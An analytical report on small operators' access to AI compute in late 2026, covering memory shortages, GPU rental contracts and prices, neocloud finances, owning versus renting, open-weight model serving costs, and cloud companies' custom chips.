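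Total spending on AI chip components rose by about $30 billion between 2024 and 2025. High-bandwidth memory made up roughly two-thirds of the increase, mainly because each chip now has more memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes and a B300 has 288.

Epoch estimates that the parts of an H200 cost about $3,480, and Nvidia sells the chip for several times as much. If memory makes up 60% of the parts cost and its price doubles, the parts would cost about $2,100 more. Nvidia could absorb that increase instead of passing it on to buyers, but it has little reason to while demand is so high.

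### Why three companies make nearly all of it

HBM is built from DRAM, so a new producer would first have to master advanced DRAM production. Many companies have left that business, as repeated price crashes caused weaker manufacturers to run out of money. Germany's Qimonda filed for insolvency in 2009, and Japan's Elpida did so in 2012 and was then bought by Micron. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron now dominate both DRAM and HBM, although state-backed Chinese companies are trying to catch up. A new plant takes at least two years to build and equip, according to CIGI's *From AI Data Centres to Your Next Smartphone*, and manufacturers still fear building too much before another crash.

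Stacking makes production harder still, because one bad layer can ruin the stack. If a manufacturer adds each layer successfully 99% of the time, about 89% of its twelve-layer stacks will work. At 97% per layer, only about 69% will. An experienced manufacturer therefore gets many more usable stacks from the same number of wafers. Chip designers also test each supplier's stacks before using them, and passing can take many months.

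HBM uses roughly three to four times as many wafers per bit as DDR5, according to TechInsights (2026), a semiconductor research firm. Its vertical wires and wide connections take up space that could store data, and a failed stack wastes the working chips in it. Rabii (2026), in *AI's memory chip shortage is quietly taxing the entire economy*, gives a factor of three. He runs a start-up developing an alternative to HBM, so he has a commercial interest in the comparison, but his figure matches the low end of TechInsights' range.

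At that ratio, the 288 gigabytes on one B300 use wafers that could have produced about 860 to 1,150 gigabytes of ordinary memory, enough for at least 27 laptops with 32 gigabytes each. All three manufacturers acknowledge that they favour HBM, according to CSIS's *The United States' Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*. The shortage reaches the volunteer, whose graphics card contains no HBM, because the same companies also make graphics memory. They are limiting its output because they prefer to use their advanced production lines for server memory, according to a Taiwanese news report by 蘇 (2026), *記憶體漲價潮再起 DRAM、NAND第4季同步上漲*.

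By late 2026, HBM was no longer clearly the best use of a wafer. TrendForce, a market research firm, expects HBM4 to cost $3 to $5.50 per gigabit in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026). *내년 메모리 시장 엇갈린 전망…낸드값 하락·D램 공급 부족*, a Korean comparison of memory forecasts (권, 2026), puts the spot price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip at $60.33 in late November. That is $3.77 per gigabit, about the same as HBM4, but DDR5 needs a third of the wafers or less for the same capacity. The comparison is loose because spot prices apply to small, immediate purchases, and large customers usually pay something else under contract. Still, it suggests that manufacturers have good reason to make more ordinary memory as well, and they can't expand both quickly from the same wafers.

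### How customers reserve memory before it exists

Memory makers and their customers used to renegotiate prices every few months, but large customers now sign contracts for three to five years. SK Hynix has such contracts with 14 customers, including the largest cloud companies, according to *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"* (권 and 박, 2026), a report on its October 2026 earnings call. These contracts usually run for five years. The customer commits to a volume and pays a deposit, and the price follows the market within an agreed range.

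These price ranges give contract customers an advantage when prices rise quickly. In the last quarter of 2026, they kept some suppliers' price increases for server memory below the market average, as 蘇's report also notes. Customers without contracts paid the full increase, if they could get the memory. If prices fell below the bottom of the range, contract customers would pay more than everyone else.

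SK Hynix told investors that its DRAM and HBM were effectively sold out through 2029, but that includes volumes still under negotiation. Signed contracts cover just over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028, according to *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026). Its HBM for 2027 is more firmly committed, because the company has already settled volumes and prices with customers, who had asked for more than twice as much as it could supply.

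The other manufacturers have also committed much of their output. Samsung has sold its HBM for 2027, and Micron has presold at least $150 billion of memory under multi-year contracts, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *AI Ate the Memory Market* (Faisal, 2026). Epoch AI noted in May 2026 that some customers had offered to pay for new SK Hynix production lines and the lithography machines in them.

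The three manufacturers had allocated all their 2027 DRAM and HBM capacity by early August, according to industry sources cited by 鲍 in *报道：存储三大原厂“2027年产能已提前售罄”，应验“明年是存储最短缺年份”*. Small and medium-sized customers that had bought in 2026 received some of it, even though the manufacturers didn't always want to give them long contracts. Buyers typically got 60–70% of what they had wanted. Some companies didn't know that July and August were the decisive months, and those that knew kept quiet to avoid sharing the supply with more competitors.

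DigiTimes, the Taiwanese outlet behind that account, said more cautiously in its own summary that manufacturers had completed "much of" their negotiations for 2027 (Han, 2026, *2027 memory capacity reportedly sold out as buyers quietly lock in supply*). Either way, a company that started looking for a large amount of 2027 memory in December 2026 was several months late.

When the university group orders a server, the price and delivery date depend on what Nvidia and the server maker reserved earlier. The server also needs ordinary memory, often about 2,000 gigabytes for eight AI chips. At the November spot price, those memory chips alone would cost about $60,000. A hyperscaler with a long-term contract may pay much less.

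A start-up that rents compute is one step further from the memory manufacturers, because it depends on a neocloud, which depends on Nvidia or a server maker. A neocloud that wants to reserve its own supply has to put down deposits years before it knows who its customers will be, and a small one may not be able to borrow the money.

### Prices and supply in late 2026

Contract prices for DRAM rose by about 80% in the second quarter of 2026 and 40% in the third, according to 东方财富网's *机构：预估Q4 DRAM合约价环比涨20%* (2026), which gives an estimate of about 20% for the fourth. TrendForce forecasts a fourth-quarter rise of 10–15% for ordinary DRAM, according to Evertiq's *AI keeps memory prices climbing in Q4 as consumer demand weakens* (2026). By the end of the year, prices would be about 2.8 times their first-quarter level if the fourth-quarter rise is 10% (1.8 × 1.4 × 1.1), and about three times if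 it is 20%.

HBM is priced under its own contracts, but it has also become expensive. At the HBM4 prices that TrendForce expects for 2027, 288 gigabytes would cost between about $6,900 and $12,700, which is two to nearly four times the estimated cost of all the parts in an H200. In August 2026, TrendForce expected memory and flash storage to account for 47% of the big cloud companies' capital spending in 2026 and 68% in 2027 (*Memory Prices Soar*, 2026). It has since lowered its forecast of memory revenue for 2027, so the 68% is probably too high.

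Some customers are ordering HBM stacks with eight layers instead of twelve so that the same number of memory chips can make more stacks and supply more AI chips. If each layer held the same amount, an AI chip with 288 gigabytes of memory would drop to 192. SK Hynix expects denser layers to make up for much of the loss, according to 董's (2026) report on the same earnings call, *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会*. A shorter stack can keep the same number of connections, so it doesn't have to be slower. The change could put more AI chips on the market, but operators with large models would need more chips to hold each copy.

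### When will the shortage ease?

SK Hynix expects the shortage to last through 2030, and Samsung expects it to last through 2028. But the research firm TrendForce expects prices to stabilise in 2027 and fall in 2028 (Morales, 2026, *Memory shortage could ease years earlier than RAM makers claim*). Counterpoint, another research firm, also considers 2028 the likely turning point, because several new groups of plants will be increasing production by then (Hwang, 2026, *Memory Solutions for Gen AI Part 27*).

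TrendForce's forecast covers contract prices for ordinary DRAM, while SK Hynix's covers whether customers can get as much memory as they want, including HBM. DRAM prices could fall somewhat while HBM remained scarce. But if they fell steadily from 2028, manufacturers would have a strong reason to move wafers back to HBM, so both forecasts are unlikely to be right all the way to 2030.

SK Hynix argues that more factories will not bring a proportional increase in memory, because HBM takes up more of their capacity and each new manufacturing process adds fewer bits per wafer than earlier ones did. Its chief financial officer expects DRAM supply to grow by about 25% in 2027, while the chairman of its parent group expects demand for memory to grow by 50–60%. If both forecasts are right, supply would cover only about four-fifths of demand in 2027, even if it had fully met demand in 2026.

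Both numbers come from a seller, and customers who expect a long shortage are more likely to sign five-year contracts. SK Hynix's building plans are more cautious than its forecast. It will put up the shells of its new plants early, but open the clean rooms in stages and install machines only as demand requires, so it could slow down quickly if the shortage ended sooner than forecast. In late October, its shares were worth about half their mid-year peak, partly because investors feared that AI spending would slow.

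Research firms have less to gain from the answer, but their forecasts have also changed quickly. In late November, TrendForce cut its forecast of 2027 DRAM revenue to about $1.15 trillion, still 69% more than in 2026. *DRAM price gains fall short as supply shrinks up to 50%* (Han, 2026) reports that a month earlier, industry sources expected DRAM supply from the leading manufacturers to shrink by 30–50% for two to three quarters. TrendForce expects supply to grow over 2027 as a whole. Both forecasts could be right if manufacturers are holding back sales to customers without long-term contracts, but neither shows that they are.

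An easing in 2028 would not help anyone who needs to buy in 2027. TrendForce expects ordinary DRAM prices to rise by 5–10% in the first quarter of 2027 and 3–8% in the second. If they then stay flat, as its latest forecast suggests they may, they will end the year 8–19% higher than at the end of 2026. The research firm IDC (2026) also expects the imbalance to continue beyond 2027 in the most important parts of the market. A university group with a fixed grant would therefore probably get less for its money by waiting a year, unless AI chips became cheaper.

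When one large customer buys less memory, other large customers may take it before small ones can. In late 2026, some Chinese cloud companies cut orders for server memory that their long-term contracts didn't cover, according to 권's November report. North American companies took the memory instead. Small operators will probably benefit only when the largest buyers have as much as they want.

The events that end the shortage could also hurt the start-up. 第一财经's *机构：需求能见度低、供应链转趋保守，2028年DRAM合约价走跌风险升温* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects weaker demand partly because Nvidia may change how it finances neoclouds. A Samsung executive has played down the danger to the AI industry because neoclouds make up only about 8% of the market. But the start-up would turn to neoclouds if it wanted to avoid the hyperscalers, and if they can't finance new chips, cheaper memory will give it little more choice.

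## What can a small operator still rent, buy and run?

In late 2026, a volunteer can rent a graphics card for less than a dollar an hour, and a university group can usually find eight AI chips if it asks several sellers. A start-up that needs 1,000 linked chips has to sign a contract, pay part of the price in advance and often commit further ahead than it can plan. Owning hardware avoids these terms, but it saves money only if the owner keeps the chips busy.

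### How rental contracts work

Cloud companies charge by the GPU-hour, which is one chip used for one hour. On-demand customers can start and stop at any time. Spot customers pay less, but the seller can take the chip back at short notice, so spot rental only suits jobs that save their progress regularly. In November 2026, spot prices for widely used chips were about 46% below on-demand prices at the same providers, according to Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index*. Reserved customers commit to months or years at an agreed price.

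According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, AI laboratories dominate the four- and five-year contracts, often for 50 or 100 megawatts at a time, enough power for roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Smaller AI companies mostly sign for one to three years. Contracts of a year or more typically require 25% to be paid in advance.

On-demand list prices don't reliably show whether chips are available. Sellers change them infrequently, so when demand rises, the chips sell out before the price moves. On-demand H100s were sold out in February and March 2026, while the average rental price stayed near $2.80 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*.

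Customers who commit for longer usually pay much less. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared what cloud builders earn per megawatt under different contracts. At SemiAnalysis' ratio of about 480 chips per megawatt, those amounts convert into rough hourly prices:

| Commitment | Contract | Revenue per megawatt per year | Rough price per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–6 months | CoreWeave's short contracts | about $40 million | $9.50 |
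| 90 days' notice after an initial period | SpaceX with Anthropic and Google (a bank's estimate) | $22–50 million | $5.20–11.90 |
| 3 years | Recent contracts at IREN, a neocloud | over $20 million | over $4.80 |
| 5 years | Average at Nscale, a neocloud | $13.5 million | $3.20 |
| 5 years | IREN with Microsoft | $9.7 million | $2.30 |

The conversion is rough because the contracts cover different chips. Timing also explains part of the gap, since Microsoft signed with IREN in late 2025, before prices rose. Long contracts aren't always cheaper. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that in April 2026 the data company Silicon Data found some customers were paying more than the on-demand price to secure future chips.

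A start-up would pay about $83 million to rent 1,000 chips for a year at CoreWeave's short-term rate, or about $20 million at Microsoft's rate. To get Microsoft's rate, it would have to commit to spending about $101 million over five years, and few sellers would trust a young company to pay that.

### Prices in 2026

The 30% rise in GPU-hour prices that Epoch AI noted dates from May 2026. SemiAnalysis measured a similar increase in the price of one-year H100 contracts, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. These contracts had cost about $3.05 an hour in the first half of 2023, and most observers had expected the price to keep falling as newer chips arrived.

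Demand rose, mainly from AI agents, open-weight models and image and video generation. Memory prices jumped at the same time. Server makers raised prices by more than their costs had risen, and some cloud operators delayed or abandoned new installations.

Rental prices rose faster for newer chips. Prices for Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, went from $2.75 to $4.08 an hour in two months, according to gmays, in *AI Compute Scarcity Emerges as GPU Rental Prices Surge 48% in Two Months*. By late November, the B200 cost $9.07 an hour on the data company Ornn's index of completed rentals, down 9% from its peak earlier that month, according to the Chinese investor page SpaceX资讯 (2026), in *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell GPU租金最高约35% 并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. H200 prices had fallen 16% from their peak and B300 prices 24%.

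Sarı's figures for early November show what a customer without a contract would find:

| Chip | Median on-demand price per hour | Listings marked available |
|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 (consumer card) | $0.48 | 57% |
| RTX 5090 (consumer card) | $0.72 | 35% |
| H100 | $3.92 | 30% |
| B200 | $7.99 | 15% |
| B300 | $9.32 | 10% |

A chip that isn't marked available may still be available, because many sellers don't publish their stock. The volunteer should have little trouble finding a card. Eight H100s would cost the university group about $31 an hour. The start-up could train a model of Covenant-72B's size on 1,000 H100s in two weeks for about $1.3 million, if it found a seller with that many linked chips available for such a short rental.

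The levels of these prices are much less certain than their direction. In mid-October, H100s cost $2.74 an hour in completed neocloud rentals but $3.53 in advertisements, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The gap is reversed for the H200, which is $6.53 on Ornn's index but has a median price of $4.61 in Sarı's listings. The indexes cover different sellers and contract lengths. Sarı also found H200 listings from $2.09 at a small provider to $13.78 at Microsoft, so a small operator can save more by comparing sellers than by waiting for the market to fall.

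### Large customers at small clouds

Even companies with huge stocks of their own chips rent from neoclouds. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, but had begun signing large rental deals with CoreWeave, Oracle and Google.

Laboratories also renew their contracts for older chips, which keeps those chips out of the one- to three-year market where the start-up is looking. When SemiAnalysis searched for 64 H100s or H200s in early 2026, half of the providers it asked had none. Some of the largest neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers, which is all the university group needs.

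A hyperscaler may control chips that a neocloud owns. In some deals, the hyperscaler signs a long contract with the neocloud and resells the compute to an AI laboratory. The neocloud can borrow more cheaply because lenders trust the hyperscaler to pay, and the hyperscaler takes a share of the revenue. A start-up trying to avoid the hyperscaler would then need its approval to use those chips.

Anthropic's lease of the Colossus 1 data centre shows how much a laboratory can pay. SpaceX, which owns the site through xAI, had trouble with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link it to its other sites, and rented it out for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*). That is about $5.70 an hour for each of the site's roughly 300,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice the hourly price of a one-year H100 contract in March. The true figure is lower because,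 according to Epoch AI, the payment also covers part of Colossus 2.

*SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that SpaceX now earns more than half its revenue from renting compute to those two companies. SpaceX also develops its own AI model, Grok, so a start-up that rents its chips does not have independent compute, because it depends on a rival developer.

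### Neocloud debt

Neoclouds buy chips mostly with borrowed money, years before customers have paid for them. CoreWeave paid $846 million in net interest in the third quarter of 2026, or 23% of its $3.66 billion revenue, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). CoreWeave plans to spend $37–39 billion on equipment and buildings in 2026, about three times its expected revenue for the year.

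CoreWeave is running short of ways to borrow more. It has ruled out new unsecured debt for now, according to Dina (2026), *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*. Customers are providing more of the money instead. They paid $2.1 billion in advance during the quarter, more than the company's operating cash flow, and CoreWeave expects a further $9 billion in prepayments, according to Global Data Center Hub (2026), *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow*.

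A neocloud with these debts has good reason to prefer one laboratory that signs for five years to dozens of start-ups that sign for one. The large contract serves as security for a loan, takes less work to sell and often brings more cash up front. CoreWeave had $132.5 billion of signed orders at the end of the quarter, ten times its expected 2026 revenue. gmays also reports that earlier in the year CoreWeave raised prices by 20% and extended its minimum contract from one year to three. The short contracts it has since disclosed suggest that it makes exceptions to this minimum, but those contracts cost about $40 million per megawatt a year.

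Prepayment also exposes the start-up to the risk that the neocloud goes bankrupt. At Sarı's median reserved price of $3.26 an hour per chip, renting 1,000 H100s for a year costs $28.6 million, so a 25% deposit would be $7.1 million. In a bankruptcy, the neocloud's secured lenders would have the first claim on the chips, and the start-up could lose both its deposit and its compute.

Nvidia is often a neocloud's main supplier and sometimes its customer. It rents compute from IREN, and Cape Fear Advisors calculates that it pays about $18–19 million per megawatt a year, nearly twice what Microsoft pays. The contract helps IREN borrow and build, but it also reserves the capacity for Nvidia. A neocloud that relies on Nvidia for both chips and income is in a weak position to offer customers a competing chip.

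### Buying a server or a graphics card

Nvidia's fastest chips usually come eight to a server, so the smallest practical order for the university group is a whole server. A single H100 card cost $25,000–35,000 in July 2026, or $200,000–280,000 for eight, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026). Spheron rents out chips, so it benefits if ownership looks expensive. The server's ordinary memory could add another $60,000 at November's spot price.

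If the group pays $400,000 for a complete server with eight H200s and uses it for four years, the server costs $100,000 a year. With cooling, it draws about 13 kilowatts, which adds about $17,000 a year at $0.15 per kilowatt-hour. The total is $117,000 a year, or $13.40 an hour whether the group uses the server or not. Renting eight H200s on demand at Sarı's median would cost about $37 an hour.

At those prices, owning is cheaper if the group uses the server for more than about 3,200 hours a year, or nearly nine hours a day. The calculation leaves out staff, repairs and floor space, which a university may provide anyway. It also leaves out the server's value after four years, which could be high if rents for older chips don't fall. SemiAnalysis found customers renewing H100 contracts at the same price they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

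Waiting times seem to have shortened. In spring 2026, customers had booked all the rental capacity due to come online before August or September. By November, sellers had unsold Nvidia servers, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. A university group looking for one server may now have some room to bargain, although the price of new machines still depends on memory, most of which manufacturers have already sold through 2027.

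The volunteer has less reason for optimism. Engadget reported in November 2026 that consumer graphics cards were expensive and showed no sign of getting cheaper, and memory makers still favour servers. Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999 in early 2025. If a shop now charges $3,500, the volunteer would have to use the card for about 5,600 hours before buying it became cheaper than renting one at $0.72 an hour, allowing for electricity. At three hours a day, that would take about five years. For occasional use, the main benefits of buying are privacy and not needing any seller's approval.

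### The cost of running a large open-weight model

Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has about 1 trillion parameters and uses 32 billion of them for each token. At two bytes per parameter, it would take up about 2,000 gigabytes, more than the 1,128 gigabytes of memory on the university group's eight H200s. But Moonshot released it in a compressed form of about 600 gigabytes, so the group can run it on one server.

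The cost of each token depends on how many the server produces in an hour:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the server ÷ millions of tokens per hour

Suppose five researchers each generate 60 tokens a second for an eight-hour day. Together they produce 8.6 million tokens, and the server costs $321 for 24 hours, so they pay about $37 per million tokens. If 100 users kept the same server busy day and night and it produced 3,000 tokens a second in total, the cost would be about $1.24 per million tokens. These speeds are assumptions, but most of the thirtyfold gap comes from how heavily people use the server.

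SemiAnalysis paid about $5 per million tokens for the AI tools its staff used in early 2026. That average probably includes input tokens, which cost less than output tokens, so it somewhat overstates the price advantage of commercial services. Token prices have since fallen sharply because of cheap open-weight models and a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026). Small operators who rent chips have faced rising costs in the same year that commercial services became cheaper.

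Busy services can charge so little mainly because they batch requests, so each read of the model's parameters serves many users. With a conventional model, which uses all its parameters for every token, batching ten requests cuts the amount of data read per token by 90%.

The saving is much smaller for a mixture-of-experts model like Kimi K2.5, because different requests need different parameters. Each of its main layers contains 384 blocks of parameters, called experts, and uses eight of them for a given token. If requests choose experts at random, the share of experts that *n* simultaneous requests need is:

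share = 1 − (376/384)^*n*

Ten requests already need 19% of the experts, and 100 need 88%. At half a byte per parameter, the reading works out as follows:

| Simultaneous requests | Gigabytes read per step | Gigabytes read per token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 16 |
| 10 | 102 | 10 |
| 100 | 451 | 4.5 |
| 1,000 | 513 | 0.5 |

With ten requests, the university group saves just over a third of the reading per token, while a commercial service with 1,000 saves 97%. Real requests aren't spread randomly across experts, so the exact numbers will differ. But the design that makes very large models cheap for a busy service helps a group of five much less. SemiAnalysis also reports that large models of this type run best on systems that link dozens of chips, which the group can't afford.

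A small operator can create its own batches if it doesn't need the answers immediately. It could collect 10,000 documents during the week and have the model summarise them overnight, 100 at a time. During those hours its costs would be close to those of a commercial service. Software agents that work on many tasks in parallel also create batches. It is expensive to run a server for one person who types a single question, reads the answer and leaves the machine idle.

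An operator can also buy tokens from a company that serves open-weight models. This isn't independent compute, because the company can refuse to serve the operator and may be able to see its data. However, several companies may offer the same model, and the operator can switch between them or later move the work to its own server, which a customer of a closed model can't do.

### Smaller and compressed models

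Quantisation reduces the number of bits that store each parameter. In a common method, the software divides the parameters into small blocks, records one scale factor for each block, and rounds every parameter to one of 16 levels. Sixteen levels need four bits, so the model takes up roughly a quarter of its usual space. Rounding causes errors, which are usually small at four bits but grow quickly below that.

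The volunteer could run a 30-billion-parameter model in this form on an RTX 5090, since it needs about 17 of the card's 32 gigabytes of memory. The time it takes to read the parameters limits the speed to about 120 tokens a second for one user. At a more realistic 80 tokens a second, a $3,500 card that runs three hours a day for four years costs about $3 per million tokens, including electricity. That is less than a tenth of what the five researchers pay to run Kimi K2.5, although the smaller model will fail at some tasks the larger one can do.

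Many tasks don't need the larger model. Phillips quotes Ara Kharazian, lead economist at the payments company Ramp, who finds that businesses can "use a fairly cheap model and get a lot of work done". He also observes that the companies that use AI most are slowing their spending fastest. If large companies that can choose any model are moving to cheaper ones, the volunteer who uses a small model gives up less than the difference in size suggests.

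### Renting spare chips from other people

Marketplaces such as Vast.ai let people rent out hardware they own. The owner installs the marketplace's software and sets a price, and customers send programs to run on the machine. The marketplace collects payment and keeps a share. Lium, a similar marketplace on the Bittensor network, had a median H100 price of $1.79 an hour in November, less than half Sarı's overall median.

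These networks suit the volunteer and sometimes the university group. On 14 November 2026, overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices* listed 29 offers for two versions of Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card with 96 gigabytes of memory, at typical prices of about $1.40 an hour. One card can hold a compressed 70-billion-parameter model, which is too large for an RTX 5090. The start-up couldn't link 1,000 chips from offers like these, because the machines are in different buildings with ordinary internet connections.

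The number of offers also shows only what owners want to rent out. A network can list thousands of cards and have very few customers, so paid hours or tokens served would measure its importance much better. Sarı found that 57% of RTX 4090 listings were available, against 30% for the H100, which is weak evidence that many consumer cards have no customer.

A volunteer who hoped to pay for an RTX 5090 by renting it out at $0.72 an hour would bring in about $6,300 a year if customers used it constantly, but only $1,260 if they used it a fifth of the time. Both figures are before electricity and the marketplace's share.

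Customers take a different risk, because the owner of the machine they rent has physical control of it, may be able to read their data, and can unplug it at any time. No single owner can shut a customer out of the whole network, but the company that runs the marketplace may be able to close the customer's account.

### Could overbuilding make chips cheap?

More than half of the world's AI compute was probably outside the five leading developers at the end of 2025, which is far more than the 1,000 chips the start-up needs. Its problem is getting those chips at a price and for a period it can afford, and this became easier in November 2026.

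SpaceX cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from $15–15.50 an hour to $10–12, according to a SemiAnalysis report summarised in 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Small customers now pay about the same as Anthropic and Google. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s, which SpaceX is now offering for early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23% below the market price at the time.

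Brokers say some AI start-ups rented more servers than they needed and are quietly looking for others to take them over, according to The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need*. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, writes that new limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia may free up more capacity, but he expects laboratories such as Anthropic and OpenAI to benefit.

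A few weeks of falling prices don't prove that companies have built too much. Even after falling, Ornn's B200 price was more than twice the $4.08 that gmays reported earlier in the year, if the two figures are comparable. SpaceX also has reasons to cut prices early, since it rents out chips mostly on short contracts and plans to install many newer ones in 2027. The memory shortage also limits how many new chips anyone can add before 2028.

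If prices keep falling, the start-up will benefit first, especially if it has avoided a long contract. The university group could rent more cheaply or buy a used server. But neoclouds borrowed expecting high rents, and some may not survive much lower ones. According to TrendForce, these smaller companies pushed prices down in 2025, while Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle kept their rates largely unchanged. A collapse in rents could therefore give the start-up cheap chips for a year or two and then leave it with fewer independent companies to rent from.

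## Do chips designed by cloud companies narrow or widen access?

Google, Amazon and Microsoft design some of their own AI chips so they can buy fewer from Nvidia. Most outsiders can use these chips only by renting them from the company that designed them, which also sells access to AI models. This limits how much choice the chips add for everyone else. By late 2026, the chips had given the largest AI developers a real alternative to Nvidia. Small operators had gained much less, though there is little sign that the chips had left them worse off.

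### Why cloud companies design chips

Google designed its first TPUs more than a decade ago for work such as voice recognition and translation (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). It now also uses TPUs to train and serve its Gemini models. Google's engineers know what software their chips will run, so they can leave out circuits that a general-purpose GPU needs.

The larger motive is cost. Nvidia sells an H200 for several times what its parts cost. A company that designs its own chip still pays TSMC, the memory makers and often a design partner such as Broadcom, but it avoids most of Nvidia's markup. Amazon chief executive Andy Jassy wrote in his 2026 letter to shareholders that he expects the company's Trainium chips to save it tens of billions of dollars a year in capital spending once they reach full scale. Microsoft introduced its Maia 200 chip in January 2026 and aims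 to get 30% more performance per dollar from it when generating text, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

These savings depend on volume. If a chip costs $500 million to develop, a company that makes a million of them spends $500 per chip on development, while a start-up that needs only 1,000 would spend $500,000 per chip. Small operators therefore can't escape Nvidia's prices by designing their own chips, and can only hope to use the ones that larger companies design.

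### Renting, buying and hosting

Someone who owns an Nvidia GPU can move it to another building, rent it out or sell it, while a TPU renter can run jobs on the chip until the contract ends. Until recently, Google offered TPUs only through its own cloud, as SiliconANGLE (2026) noted in February, and Amazon earned money from its chips only by renting them out.

Google began delivering TPU systems to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026 but expects most of the revenue from these sales in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. Morgan Stanley's estimates, cited by IEEE ComSoc, follow the same pattern, rising from 0.3 gigawatts of TPU systems sold in the second half of 2026 to 3.2 gigawatts in 2027.

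Amazon will start selling Trainium in late 2027, according to TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Amazon Tests Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers Ahead of Systems Rollout* (2026) reports that Amazon is still testing the chips in third-party data centres and plans to sell complete systems instead of individual chips.

| Chip | Can outsiders rent it? | Can outsiders own it? |
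|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GPU | Yes, from most clouds and neoclouds | Yes, and they can resell it |
| Google TPU | Yes, from Google Cloud, and from a separate company in 2027 | Selected customers, since the second quarter of 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium | Yes, from Amazon's cloud | From late 2027, as complete systems |
| Microsoft Maia | Anthropic is reportedly in talks to do so | No reported sales |

The separate company in the TPU row is a new cloud business that will rent out TPUs. The investment firm Blackstone will own most of it and is putting in $5 billion to open 500 megawatts of capacity in 2027, according to Futuriom's *Google and Blackstone to Create TPU Cloud Service* (2026). That is enough power for about 240,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. A start-up could then rent TPUs from a company whose main owner doesn't develop AI models, although Google is a partner and might have a say in who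 the customers are.

Sundar Pichai, who runs Google's parent company, said in April that Google would deliver TPUs to a "select group of customers", naming AI laboratories, financial firms and high-performance computing. Vahdat counts nearly 100 TPU customers, including universities, but that number seems to include customers who rent TPUs. The documentation for SGLang, a widely used program for serving open-weight models, still lists Google Cloud as the only place to get a TPU.

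Order size is another obstacle. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) reports that Google builds Ironwood, its seventh-generation TPU, in racks of 64 chips. The university group wants only eight chips. The start-up would need 16 racks, a plausible order for a data centre but a small one next to Anthropic's commitment to more than a million TPUs. Anthropic is buying about 400,000 of those and renting the rest.

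### When does it pay to refuse a competitor?

If Google controls a chip that its competitors need, it could weaken them by refusing to supply it. Economists call this foreclosure. Akimitsu takes the concept from Patrick Rey and Jean Tirole, who define it as a firm denying competitors access to a bottleneck input that it controls.

Foreclosure only works if competitors can't find a good substitute. It is only worthwhile if the owner gains more from weaker competition than it loses by turning a customer away:

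competitor's lost sales × share that moves to the owner × owner's profit margin > profit given up on the chips

Suppose that each year a start-up sells $30 million of AI services and Google makes a $6 million profit from renting it 1,000 TPUs. Google refuses to renew the contract, and the start-up closes. If a fifth of the start-up's sales move to Gemini and Google keeps half of that money as profit, Google gains $3 million a year but loses $6 million, so refusing leaves it $3 million a year worse off.

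If chips are scarce and another customer is waiting for the same 1,000 TPUs, Google loses nothing by refusing the start-up and keeps the $3 million. Jassy described such a market in October 2026, when he said customers were taking Amazon's capacity almost as fast as the company installed it (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). But if the start-up can rent Nvidia GPUs for a similar price, it may not close, and Google gains almost nothing by refusing it.

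Rey and Tirole argue that foreclosure can make sense even for a monopolist, which some economists doubt because a monopolist can already collect its full profit through the price of the input. Their reason is that the monopolist has trouble keeping its promises. Once it has sold to one customer at a high price, it has an incentive to sell to that customer's competitors too. The first customer expects this and won't pay as much. A monopolist that also competes in its customers' market has a reason to hold back, because new competitors would hurt its own business.

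Google and Amazon make their chips available to their largest competitors. Google sold so much TPU capacity to outsiders that its own researchers had to queue for the rest, according to The Next Web's *Google has sold so much TPU capacity*. One of the main customers is Anthropic, whose models compete with Google's Gemini. Ibarra and colleagues expect Anthropic to use more TPUs than Google's own AI laboratory by 2029. Amazon has promised Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts of Trainium capacity and OpenAI about 2 gigawatts.

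Small competitors can't place orders like these. A cloud company with too few chips will serve its largest customers first, so a start-up may be unable to get TPUs even if Google doesn't object to the competition.

Google can also stay ahead of competitors by charging them more for its chips than it spends on them. Ibarra and colleagues estimate that an Ironwood chip costs Google $1.03 an hour to own and run. Their performance comparisons imply that a large outside buyer would pay about $1.21, or 17% more. The start-up would probably pay even more. Its costs would always be higher than Google's for the same chip, though they might still be lower than with Nvidia's chips.

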